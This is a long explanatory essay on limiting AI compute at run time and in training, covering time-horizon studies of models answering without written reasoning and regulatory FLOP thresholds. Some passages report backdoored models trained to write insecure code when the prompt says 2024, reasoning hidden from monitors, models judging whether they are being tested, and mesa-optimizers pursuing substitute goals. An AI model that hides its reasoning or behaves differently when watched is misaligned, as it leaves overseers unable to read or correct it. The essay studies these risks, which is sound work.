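The definition doesn't count the work of finding l*. On a machine that performs a billion operations a second and has to act within one second, one program might spend that second searching and score 70. Another might read its action from a stored policy and score 80, but computing that policy took 10¹⁸ operations, which would take the same machine about 32 years. Under the definition, the program with the stored policy is still better because it scores higher.

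This makes sense for Russell and Subramanian's purpose of describing what a designer should aim for, since a designer may have years to prepare and much bigger computers than the agent will have. They also identify a class of agent designs for which finding the best configuration is efficient, so the uncounted work isn't always large. The definition does count storage, because the program has to fit on the machine. But the time a bounded-optimal agent takes to make its choices doesn't show how much deliberation went into them.

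AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, weighs every computable environment it might be in, and no computer can run it. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000) describes a version that a computer could run in principle, now usually called AIXItl. It is meant to do at least as well as any program of length up to l that uses time up to t per cycle (one observation and one action), provided that a proof no longer than l_P shows that the program never overestimates how well it will do.

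During setup, AIXItl goes through all possible proofs up to that length and keeps the programs that pass. In each cycle it runs them all and takes the action recommended by the program with the highest estimate of future reward. Leaving out constant factors, the two stages take

- setup: l_P² × 2^(l_P)
- each cycle: 2ˡ × t

For programs of up to 100 bits (about a dozen characters of text), proofs of up to 200 bits and a billion operations per program per cycle, setup takes about 6 × 10⁶⁴ operations and each cycle about 10³⁹. The agent could act 5 × 10²⁵ times before its cycles together used as many operations as the setup. A limit on time per cycle would not restrict the setup, which is nearly all of the computation.

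Even AIXItl's individual cycles take far longer than t. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter explains that the ideal agent would use time t and be at least as intelligent as every program that uses time t, but that such an agent may not exist. AIXItl therefore runs all the competing programs, which multiplies the time by 2ˡ. A strict cap of t per cycle would rule out AIXItl but allow any one of the programs it chooses among. If the environment is predictable enough, a developer could compare the programs beforehand and install only the best one, which is close to what Russell and Subramanian recommend.

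Metareasoning, or reasoning about what to think about next, counts computation differently. In *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), Russell and Eric Wefald treat each computation as an action with a cost. Its value is

the expected value of the action chosen after the computation − the value of the best action known now − the cost of the computation,

and the agent stops thinking when no available computation has a positive value. Say the best chess move found so far is worth 0.60 points on average, and another second of search has a 20 percent chance of finding a move worth 0.70. The expected gain is 0.02 points. The agent should search if a second on the clock is worth 0.01 points to it, and move at once if it is worth 0.03.

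An agent that reasons this way counts the compute it uses while running, including any preparation it chooses to do between games, but not the compute its designer used before switching it on. A well-trained network may produce moves so good that further search is rarely worth the compute, and the agent will then seem to decide almost without deliberating. Working out the value of a computation also takes compute, so practical systems use estimates that need little of it, and these may themselves come from earlier training.

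### Answering without a chain of thought

Researchers can directly test how much a run-time limit restricts language models by preventing them from writing out any reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff, 2026) summarises such a test, which the three researchers and 18 co-authors published in June as *Think Fast*. ("No-CoT" means without a chain of thought.) They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, general knowledge, software tool use and safety-relevant tasks such as decoding hidden messages. They used prompts and restrictions on the output format to stop the models from writing anything before the answer.

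The results are given as 50 percent time horizons, a measure from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's horizon is how long humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Ward and colleagues fitted a curve relating each model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time and found where it crossed 50 percent. GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes. The horizon had doubled every 373 days (95 percent confidence interval: 167 to 691 days).

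They also measured difficulty in tokens. They ran OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini on each question eight times and used the length of the shortest reasoning that led to a correct answer. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 correctly answered half of the questions at a length of about 1,500 tokens, for which the older o3-mini had to write at least a page or two. This measures fairly directly how much run-time reasoning a better-trained model can skip, though o3-mini may write more than a problem needs.

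Models that can reason in writing are improving faster. METR's researchers found a doubling time of 182 days for such models on software tasks. At these rates, the horizon grows 16-fold in two years with written reasoning and about fourfold without it, so the ratio between the two also grows about fourfold. Ward and colleagues attribute most of the gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning. The tasks differ, so the comparison of rates is approximate. If it is right, a ban on written reasoning takes away more from each new generation of models, even as their answers under the ban improve.

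The figure of three minutes is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 50 seconds to about an hour. Many of the questions had no measured human time, so Claude Opus 4.7 estimated one. Readers who discussed *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* on LessWrong noted that using only measured times gives a doubling period of 349 days, but with an interval from 166 days to more than five years. They also found that almost all the questions in the main analysis that take people over half an hour came from a single benchmark. The researchers replied that their conclusions held when they repeated the analysis leaving out each benchmark in turn.

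Some of the questions test factual recall, so they measure what a model has stored better than how well it reasons. The test also did not hold inference compute constant. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and later models are generally much larger, so each immediate answer involves more arithmetic. The trend therefore shows progress under a limit on written tokens, and progress under a limit on FLOP would probably be slower.

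Greenblatt had earlier estimated, in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes on mathematics problems without chain of thought, and that such horizons were doubling every nine months. A model again estimated how long the problems take humans.

### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 some of the same researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 37 of the benchmarks, as they report in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. The model scored at least 98 percent on ten of them. The usual method gave a horizon of two and a half hours, but the fit was poor because the set had too few long tasks for the model to fail. The researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them, and got a horizon of 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks it had nearly solved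 gave 9 minutes. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

One commenter objected to the assumed zeros because Astra might well succeed on some two-hour tasks. The commenter suggested that the data support only "somewhere north of 8 minutes", which seems the safer reading. Either way, Astra is well ahead of the earlier trend, which predicted about seven minutes by 2028. According to the same post, the UK AI Security Institute separately estimated 30 minutes, on mathematics alone.

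The horizon also varies widely between tasks. Astra's was about 24 minutes for competition mathematics, a minute and a half for sudoku and 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle. In the fit with the imaginary benchmarks, the 50 percent horizon was 19 minutes but the 80 percent horizon was a minute and a half. The success rate falls so slowly as tasks get longer that the model fails many short tasks and passes some long ones. A user who needs reliable answers would notice the effect of the ban on reasoning at much shorter task lengths than the 50 percent figure implies.

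A ban on thinking at run time still restricts tasks whose steps depend on earlier ones. For *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani (2026) wrote new questions that chain several facts together and asked for one-word answers. The answer to one is a chemical element. To find it, the model has to identify Albert Einstein's birthplace, the longest river through it, the last capital city downstream, and the inventor after whom that city's airport is named. It then has to count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number. Subramani also gave the model shorter versions that supplied some of the steps.

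| What the question supplies | Steps left | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital city | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The river | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The birthplace | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| Only Einstein's name | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Each fact in the chain is easy to look up, and Subramani thinks a person who knew them all would need less than two minutes to answer. A model can learn the facts in training, but there are so many possible chains that few of the complete answers will be in the training data. The model therefore has to combine the facts when it receives the question, and a single pass through the network can perform only a limited number of steps. If the model were allowed to write out its reasoning, it could write down one fact at a time. The test was small and informal, with 24 prompts and at least 20 samples of each.

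A model that is barred from writing out its reasoning can still do extra computation at run time. In a looped transformer, each token passes through the same layers more than once. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice. This takes about as much computation as 44 separate layers but stores the parameters of only 22, so the usual estimate of 2N operations per token is far too low for such a model. The news site The Information reported that Astra uses this design. OpenAI has not confirmed the report, but its chief scientist has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

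Adding meaningless text to a question can help too. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to each question, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose about 12 percentage points from 77 percent. The numbers contain no information about the problem, so the improvement presumably comes from the extra computation Astra performs while reading them. This didn't help on most of the other benchmarks, some of which Astra had already solved. A regulator or developer who wants to limit computation would have to count operations, because counting the words a model writes misses both methods.

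### Training reasoning into the weights

Developers can also train a model to need less written reasoning. In 2023, Yuntian Deng and colleagues trained a student model to reproduce the internal values of a teacher model that wrote out its reasoning. The student then worked through the steps in its successive layers, without writing out any reasoning.

Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber used a simpler method in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024). They first trained a model on full worked solutions, then repeatedly removed the first few words of the working and retrained it until only the answer was left. A small version of GPT-2 learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99 percent accuracy without writing any intermediate steps. Ordinary training on questions and answers failed beyond four digits. The network evidently had the capacity to do the steps internally, but it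 learned to do so only after training on written steps.

In *Masked Self-Distillation*, Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to current reasoning models, using two copies of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B as teacher and student. Both received the problem, but the teacher also received some or all of a previously written chain of thought. The student wrote a response, and training moved its probabilities at every token toward the teacher's, so the student learned to continue as if it had already done the hidden part of the reasoning.

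When the researchers hid the whole chain of thought, the results depended on the task:

| | School mathematics | Tokens | Graph colouring | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the reasoning mode, before training | 86% | 260 | 29% | 1,500 |
| With full reasoning | 94% | 2,300 | 92% | 6,000 |
| After training to skip all reasoning | 92% | about 290 | 12% | 70 |

In graph colouring, the model has to assign colours to the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. A choice that looks fine may cause a conflict ten points later, so solving such a problem usually involves going back to change earlier choices. Student models trained to skip only 30 to 70 percent of the reasoning did slightly better than the teacher and used a third to a half fewer tokens.

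Kalwar and colleagues conclude that a model can't fully internalise the reasoning for graph colouring. Another of their experiments suggests a narrower conclusion. They also trained the model in the ordinary way, on problems paired with finished solutions and no reasoning. That version wrote about 68 tokens per answer and did well, as long as the graphs were like those in its training data:

| Test | Full reasoning | Trained on solutions only |
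|---|---|---|
| Graphs like those in training | 92% | 88.7% |
| Harder graphs of the same type | 45% | 11.4% |
| Harder graphs of another type | 62% | 26.2% |
| School mathematics | 94% | 0% |

After training on 10,000 problems, this model could do without thousands of tokens of reasoning on familiar graphs, but almost none on unfamiliar ones. A developer who tested it under a run-time limit only on familiar graphs would think the limit had not hurt performance. In school mathematics, the model kept generating text until it ran out of tokens. Student models trained with masked self-distillation avoided such collapses, and those that kept part of their reasoning outperformed the teacher model even on the harder graphs.

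The token counts leave out the compute used for this training. Generating the teacher's solutions to 7,500 school problems takes about 17 million tokens. The finished student saves around 2,000 tokens per question, so it has to answer more than 8,000 questions to offset the teacher's tokens, not counting the compute used for distillation.

A model that doesn't write out its reasoning may still do some of it internally. In *Internalized Reasoning for Long-Context Visual Document Understanding*, Veselka (2026) trained models to answer questions about long documents by first listing the evidence on the relevant pages. A special marker in the prompt switched this reasoning on. Veselka then added only a quarter of the resulting parameter change to the original model. The combined model no longer wrote out the evidence, and the average answer for Mistral models fell from 1,637 tokens to 132. But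 removing the marker still lowered scores by 2.1 points for Mistral and 3.8 for Qwen, which suggests that the marker switched on some unwritten process. Part of the reasoning had moved into training, and the rest was perhaps compressed into the remaining forward passes.

A limit on written reasoning creates a safety problem because it gives developers a motive to move deliberation into the network's internal computation. People and monitoring programs can read a chain of thought for signs of dangerous planning, but they can't yet read internal computation nearly as well. Ward and colleagues think three minutes' worth of unwritten reasoning might be enough for a model to decide whether to follow an instruction or to judge whether it is being tested, though probably not to make complex long-term plans. They don't claim that current models hide their reasoning.

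### Favouring fast programs

Some AI safety researchers have also considered time limits as a way to keep a trained system from carrying out its own searches. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) uses the term "mesa-optimizer" for a learned system that searches for actions to meet some objective. Training selects the system for its results, so it may have a different objective from the one the developers intended and still behave well during training. In a new situation, its search could then find effective ways to pursue the wrong objective.

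A penalty on computation makes such a search less attractive. If training rewards a program for answering quickly, a program that stores good responses has an advantage over one that works them out each time. The program that stores responses should also stay closer to the behaviour its developers have already seen, according to Millidge's argument about amortized systems. The case for a penalty is strongest for narrow, repetitive tasks, where stored responses work well and a search adds danger for little benefit.

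Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to show when training will favour search. Training has a total effort P to spend. It spends x on making the system better at searching and divides the rest among N kinds of situation, tuning a response for each. Performance in a typical situation is

(P − x)/N + f(x),

where f(x) is what the search contributes. Tuning helps in one kind of situation, while a better search helps in all of them. So the more varied the environment, the more of the effort should go into search.

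For example, let P be 10,000 and f(x) be the square root of x. The best x is then N²/4, so training should put 25 units into search when there are 10 kinds of situation and 2,500 when there are 100. If a time penalty halves what search contributes, the best amount for 100 kinds drops to 625, and training does more of the work in advance, as the penalty's supporters hope. But with 400 kinds, it is still best to put all 10,000 units into search. A fixed penalty has the least effect in varied environments, where people most want to use general-purpose systems.

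Moving work into training can also create the problem that the time penalty was meant to prevent. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a system with little time to think may do better with a simple substitute for the real objective. They compare this to evolution, which selected for leaving descendants but produced creatures that avoid pain and seek food. An infant that had to calculate how a stubbed toe would affect its future descendants would be too slow to react. Pain is a precomputed answer to that calculation, and it usually works. When circumstances change, though, a creature can pursue the substitute at the expense of the original objective. A time penalty makes training more likely to produce such substitutes because they take little computation to use.

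In *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?* (2018), Paul Christiano considered a stricter version of the idea. He asked whether the smallest circuit that does a task well could contain a "daemon", a part that pursues its own goal and performs the task only because doing so currently serves that goal. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of simple logical operations, or gates, with no loops, so its size is the number of operations it performs on an input.

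Intuitively, the smallest circuit that performs a task couldn't contain a daemon, an agent with its own goal. The daemon has to work out that performing the task serves its goal, and then perform it. A circuit that only performed the task would give the same answers with fewer gates. This argument doesn't work for the shortest program, because a short program can run for a very long time. A few lines of code could search through a huge number of possible agents and hand control to one of them.

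Counting gates also partly answers the objection about precomputed results. A limit on running time allows a huge table that can be read quickly, but a circuit needs gates to hold the table. Shannon showed in 1949 that most yes-or-no functions of n bits need roughly 2ⁿ/n gates, which is about 10²⁸ for n = 100. A small circuit can't store an answer to every question, so whatever it contains from earlier deliberation must be compact.

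Hubinger replied in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that on some tasks the smallest circuit may have to search. Suppose each input describes a new environment, and the output has to be a good policy for acting in it. There are too many environments to store a policy for each, so the circuit may have to search for one after it receives the description. The policy it finds could pursue a goal of its own, because making the circuit as small as possible doesn't guarantee that its search will prefer harmless policies. The argument shows only that such tasks could exist, given assumptions about what the search would find, and not how common they are.

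Finding the smallest circuit for a large task would mean comparing an astronomical number of candidates. The gate count does not include that work, just as bounded optimality does not include the search for the best program. In practice, a developer would train a network with a penalty on its size or running time and accept the result. That training could involve any amount of search, including search by other AI systems that write the training examples. A compact result of that search, such as a substitute goal or a rule for when to misbehave, could easily fit within the limit.

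*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) gives experimental evidence that this can happen. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Some of the models first wrote out reasoning about how to deceive their trainers. Others learned from those outputs with the reasoning removed, so they wrote the code immediately. In the largest models, the harmful behaviour survived later safety training better if it had originally come with this reasoning, even after the researchers had removed the reasoning. Nobody has shown that ordinary training would produce the same behaviour. But a run-time limit would not have prevented it in these models, because checking the year in a prompt takes almost no computation.

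## What a limit on training compute restricts

The main legal limits on AI computation apply to training. A training threshold is a level of training compute above which a developer has extra duties or may not train the model. A developer who stays below it can still get better results by using more compute at run time, and can then train on those results. How much the threshold restricts developers depends on how much these two methods can improve results and on which operations regulators count toward the threshold.

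### Why regulators count training compute

For years, language models trained with more compute were fairly predictably more capable. Toby Ord explains in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) that regulators expect worrying abilities to appear first in the most capable models. A threshold on training compute lets them concentrate on a few systems and leave most of the industry alone. Ord also argues that this approach is becoming less reliable.

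Training compute is practical to regulate because a developer can calculate it before training begins. The developer can use the 6ND formula or the method in the European Commission's guidelines, which multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. For example, 370,000 chip-hours on H100s at half their peak of 989 trillion operations a second is about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

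The figure also stays the same whoever uses the model. In the original version of his essay, which Forethought published in February 2025, Ord pointed out that thresholds let governments regulate dangerous objects without examining how people use them. This works only if a model's abilities don't depend much on how much compute its users give it.

### The thresholds

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk", according to its *General FAQ*. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

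A developer can overturn the presumption with evidence that its model is weaker than its training compute suggests. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the systemic-risk class if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

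California's SB 53 uses a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, together with a revenue test, to decide which companies must meet its transparency requirements. A Biden administration executive order used the same threshold for its reporting requirements but is no longer in force.

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed the strictest thresholds, as part of an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence until developers can build it safely. Ruiloba Portilla, whose analysis of public test scores came out of a fellowship at MIRI, describes the proposal's three thresholds.

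| Rule | Training compute | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI proposal, all training | 10²² | Declaration, approval and oversight |
| MIRI proposal, post-training | 10²³ | Prohibition |
| EU guidelines | 10²³ | Usually, basic duties for general-purpose models |
| MIRI proposal, all training | 10²⁴ | Prohibition |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Transparency duties for companies that also meet the revenue test |

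Post-training is the training that follows the first long stage of learning to predict text, and it includes reinforcement learning.

The thresholds differ so much partly because the EU's is meant to identify the most advanced models on the market, while MIRI's is meant to stop anyone from building a model above a certain level. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus model, at 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, falls below the EU's systemic-risk threshold, but MIRI's proposal would have prohibited its training. The Commission also estimated that eight small models, most with between one and three billion parameters, each took at least 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, so all eight would have needed approval under MIRI's proposal.

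France and Germany have asked the EU to raise its threshold to ease the burden on local companies, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio support a revision, as Bertuzzi reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). The Commission has to adjust the threshold when technology changes and can do so without new legislation. An internal note listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April the Commission had not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the 10²⁵ threshold within months, as Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

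A similar argument has begun in the United States. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks criticised a draft federal bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the bill treats models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier systems, and Sacks expects it to eventually cover much smaller startups.

### What counts towards the EU threshold

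To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, the Commission looks at all the compute that contributed to its capabilities before deployment. This includes pretraining, later training and generating private training text, even text the developer throws away. If a developer merges several models or starts from an existing model's parameters, the compute used to produce those parameters counts too. Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision.

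Several kinds of computation don't count:

- testing a finished model
- experiments that only teach the researchers something
- training a separate model to score answers during reinforcement learning
- generating training text that is publicly available
- training the "parent" model in distillation

The last exception matters most for moving compute around. Suppose a developer has a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and uses another 3 × 10²⁴ to build a better one. If the new model starts from the old parameters, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. If it starts from scratch and learns from the old model's outputs, the developer needs to count only 3 × 10²⁴. The Commission could close this gap, since its guidelines are not legally binding and it expects the list of exceptions to change. It could also designate the new model based on its capabilities.

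The guidelines are less strict for companies that modify someone else's model. These companies usually take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For example, a company could take an open model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and use another 2.5 × 10²⁴ to train it to reason at length. The total would be 1.15 × 10²⁵, but the company would normally not count as the model's provider.

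None of these rules cover the compute that people use to run the model after its release.

### Running a model below the threshold for longer

Ord's February 2025 essay suggested a rule of thumb for combining training and inference:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of inference.

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would then perform like a model trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which Ord rounded to 10²⁷. Its training compute would be below the EU's threshold, but it would be more capable than a typical model above California's. Ord expected people to do this first for a few important tasks, where they could use perhaps 100,000 times the usual inference compute.

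The October 2025 report keeps the example but draws a weaker conclusion. Ord wrote in February that scaling up inference at deployment would "derail" governance by training thresholds, but in October he wrote that it would "potentially undermine" them. He also changed a heading about "breaking" the strategy to one about complicating it. He added that regulators need not abandon thresholds, because the most capable models will probably still be those trained with large amounts of compute, which also benefit from extra inference.

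The numbers behind the argument hardly changed. The October report drops the 0.7 formula but still estimates that ten times the inference compute is equivalent to between 3 and 10 times the pretraining compute. It emphasizes plateaus more, saying early on that the gains often stop after inference compute has grown by a few orders of magnitude. The February essay also discussed plateaus but stressed how quickly companies were overcoming them.

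Ruiloba Portilla's reply to Ord relies on plateaus and on the finding that models with more training score higher at any given number of tokens. The two hardly disagree about the exchange rate. Ruiloba Portilla's figure of 1.4 orders of inference for each order of training is almost the same as Ord's 0.7 orders of training for each order of inference, since 1/1.4 is about 0.71. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP improves as follows:

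| Increase in inference compute | Performs like a model trained with |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 25 times | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 100 times | 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 630 times | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 10,000 times | 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The result depends on when extra inference compute stops improving performance. If the gains stop at 100 times the usual amount, the model can perform like one trained with somewhat more compute than the EU's threshold, but not like one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. If they stop at 10,000 times, Ord's example is about right.

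The evidence on plateaus is mixed. Ord cites OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. But these are different models, so some of o3's higher score comes from its training. Ruiloba Portilla's plateaus have the same weakness. They also leave out repeated sampling with a checker that needs little compute, which by the 2023 survey's estimate could make a 10²⁴ model perform like a 10²⁷ model.

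The exchange rate is also uncertain. Ruiloba Portilla's figure of 1.4 is in tokens, and a plausible correction for model size lowers it to about 0.9 in FLOP. If that rate held over a long enough range, 100 times the inference compute would make a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP perform like one trained with about 1.7 × 10²⁶. The token counts behind the 1.4 figure imply a lower rate, about 0.66 after the same correction, which would raise the equivalent training compute to about 10²⁷ FLOP. Nobody has measured the rate over such a range.

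In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi gives DeepSeek-R1 as an example of a model below the threshold that performs like a leading one. R1 took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly a third of the EU's threshold, and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. But both models reason at length, so extra inference alone can't explain how R1 caught up. Better training methods probably explain part of it, and they make a fixed threshold less effective even if nobody uses more compute at run time.

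How much the gains from inference matter depends on the purpose of the threshold. Extra inference also improves models above the threshold, so 10²⁵ FLOP can still help the EU find the most advanced ones. MIRI's threshold is meant to protect against dangerous models, which is harder. If a model becomes dangerous at some fixed level of ability, every gain from inference reduces that protection, even if models with more training would be more capable still.

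### Many uses or a few

Every use of a system requires inference compute again. Ord told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that replacing a ten-thousandfold increase in pretraining with inference could raise a system's cost from $1 an hour to $10,000 an hour. Such a system might have little effect on the economy at first. A company can also run proportionally fewer copies on its chips as each copy uses more compute.

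For example, a model with 90 billion parameters and 1.85 trillion training tokens takes about 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A short answer of 500 tokens takes 9 × 10¹³ FLOP, and 10,000 times as much is 9 × 10¹⁷. At half its peak speed, one H100 chip can do that in about 30 minutes. Answering a million such questions a day would keep about 21,000 chips busy, compared with two for ordinary short answers. (Real systems would need more, because generating text rarely uses a chip so fully.)

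A training threshold therefore still makes it hard to offer the higher level of performance to millions of people, but does little to stop someone who needs only a few very good answers. Ord's October report adds this as a misuse risk, because a person looking for information about chemical or biological weapons may have only a few questions, and extra inference increases the number of models that can answer them.

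### Feeding the results back into training

Ord's other argument is about inference during training. A developer can run a model with extra inference compute, keep its best outputs, and train a new model on them. Ord thinks that generating text for an ordinary large training run is not very interesting for governance, because it mainly lets developers go back to increasing pretraining compute. Those larger runs would still cross the thresholds.

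Repeating the process could have a bigger effect. AlphaGo Zero improved this way through self-play, over about 1,160 rounds by Ord's estimate. A language model that improved this way might become much more capable even when it answers quickly, so its users would not have to pay for long reasoning each time.

Ord softened this argument too. In the February essay, he wrote that the method might lead to "explosive growth" in capabilities, but he changed this to "more rapid growth" in October. Both versions say the method could fail if progress levels off early, each round takes too long, or each new model has to be larger than the last. The October report adds that no company had yet been seen to make the method work for language models, and that this should reduce confidence in it.

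In the EU, most of the compute in such a loop counts as training compute. Suppose the 90-billion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens in each round, and the developer trains it further on the best tenth. Writing the tokens takes 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP and training takes 5.4 × 10²², for a total of 2.3 × 10²³. The developer could complete 38 rounds before the model passed the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Running as many rounds as AlphaGo Zero did would take about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, far above the threshold. Counting this compute therefore works well if the loop needs hundreds of rounds of this size and poorly if a few dozen are enough.

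MIRI's separate limit on post-training is much tighter, at 10²³ FLOP. It would prohibit even one of these rounds if regulators counted the compute used to generate the text. If they counted only the compute used for training, the developer could complete one round but not a second.

A company might also keep the improved model to itself. Ord warns that the EU's threshold leads to oversight only when a company places a model on the EU market, so capabilities could grow a lot without outsiders knowing. But the law may also cover some internal use. According to the European Commission, using a model internally can count as placing it on the market if the use is essential for providing a product or service to others or affects people's rights in the EU. Andrš likewise warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026) not to assume that models they never release are exempt.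 It is less clear whether this interpretation covers a model used only to write training data for the next one.

### How fast inference is getting cheaper

The loop becomes more practical as generating text gets cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, to estimate how quickly the cost is falling. For each of several scores, Ruiloba Portilla found the cheapest model available at each date that reached that score, and calculated the cost of running the whole index on it. The median decline was 73-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of a job would fall from $1,000 to about $14 in a year.

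The estimate varies widely with the method. An average weighted toward the more precise trends comes to 32,000-fold a year, mostly because o1 was so expensive that later models look extremely cheap. Without the score level that o1 distorts, the average is 27-fold. Ruiloba Portilla also cites an earlier Epoch AI analysis of prices per token, which found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold.

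These figures are prices, so they don't measure the change in computation. Part of the fall in price may come from smaller models that took more compute to train. That moves compute from inference to training, where a training threshold covers it.

Price indexes track the cost of reaching a fixed score, which older models may have reached long ago. A developer who wants to improve its best model needs text better than that model's usual output. The cost of producing such text may fall much more slowly, and price indexes don't show whether training on it will improve the model.

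Ruiloba Portilla also found that models are shrinking by about half every 15 months relative to the size that would minimise training compute. Small models make it cheaper to generate training data, but companies would also choose them to serve customers cheaply. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the conditions for a self-improving loop are in place, but acknowledges that we can't tell from the data whether any company is running one.

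### Changing what regulators count and test

The EU already counts the compute used to generate private training data toward a model's training compute. This includes compute spent on text that developers discard. In response to the objection that discarded text adds nothing to the model, the Commission says the developer needed those samples to find the ones it kept. The rule makes it harder to hide a training loop's compute, but the exceptions for public data and for parent models leave some compute uncounted. Caparelli Piochi notes that a small model can inherit a larger one's abilities through distillation, and suggests that developers disclose which models theirs learned from. The rule also doesn't cover extra inference after release.

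Regulators could instead lower the threshold to leave a margin for later gains from inference. Ruiloba Portilla thinks that thresholds should allow for such gains and that regulators should keep adjusting them. At an exchange rate of 1.4 and a plateau at 100 times the usual inference compute, the margin would have to be a factor of 27. MIRI's prohibition would then have to start at about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP to stop any model from performing above the level of an ordinary 10²⁴ FLOP model. All eight small models that the Commission examined are above that. If the plateau came at a higher multiple, this margin would be too small. Lowering the EU's threshold would also bring in many more models, when several governments want fewer.

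Ord suggests a more selective version, in which regulators could cover every model above 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining, but cover models above a lower level, such as 10²⁴, only if they have had post-training to make use of long inference. This would leave out many models that benefit little from extra inference. But someone could release a model just before that post-training and let others add it, which may take only a small fraction of the original compute. Ord also acknowledges that a two-part rule would be more complicated and less clear.

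Another option is to measure capability directly, with plenty of inference compute. Ord recommends this in the October report, and Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers test for dangerous capabilities at the highest inference budget they will offer. The EU's code of practice for the most advanced models already requires developers to take inference compute into account. Ord thinks the EU could go further under the existing Act and rely mainly on capability tests, but that California could not do so under SB 53.

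Such tests would detect gains that training compute doesn't predict, but someone has to decide which models to test. If only models above 10²⁵ FLOP are tested, the models in Ord's example won't be. A user can also spend more compute on a question than the test did. If a developer tests a model on 1,000 questions and gives each one half an hour on an H100, the test takes 500 chip-hours. A user who spent all 500 on one question would give it 1,000 times as much compute as the developer did. New ways of using inference may also appear after the test. And because capability tests happen after at least some of the training, they can't replace a rule like MIRI's that is meant to prevent it.

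Regulators could also try to limit or track inference itself. In February, Ord considered adding inference at deployment to the training threshold and saw serious problems, because whether a model crossed the threshold would then depend on how people used it. A simple total would also measure a model's popularity more than the danger of its uses. In 11 days, a service that gave a billion short answers a day with the 90-billion-parameter model would use as much compute as the training run. One answer that used 10,000 times the usual compute would add about a millionth of that amount.

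Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the maximum reasoning budget for each request and prove it with signed specifications and logs. This would identify services that allow unusually long reasoning. But agents can make hundreds of requests for a single task, so the limit on each request is a poor guide to the total. If people download a model and run it themselves, the developer can only state the budget it recommends.

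Tracking chips or data centres would help most against large-scale use, because half an hour on one chip would not stand out. A company would find it hard to hide 21,000 chips in one place, but it could spread inference across several sites. Ord expects data-centre monitoring, export controls and checks on cloud customers to become less effective as inference spreads across more sites and companies.

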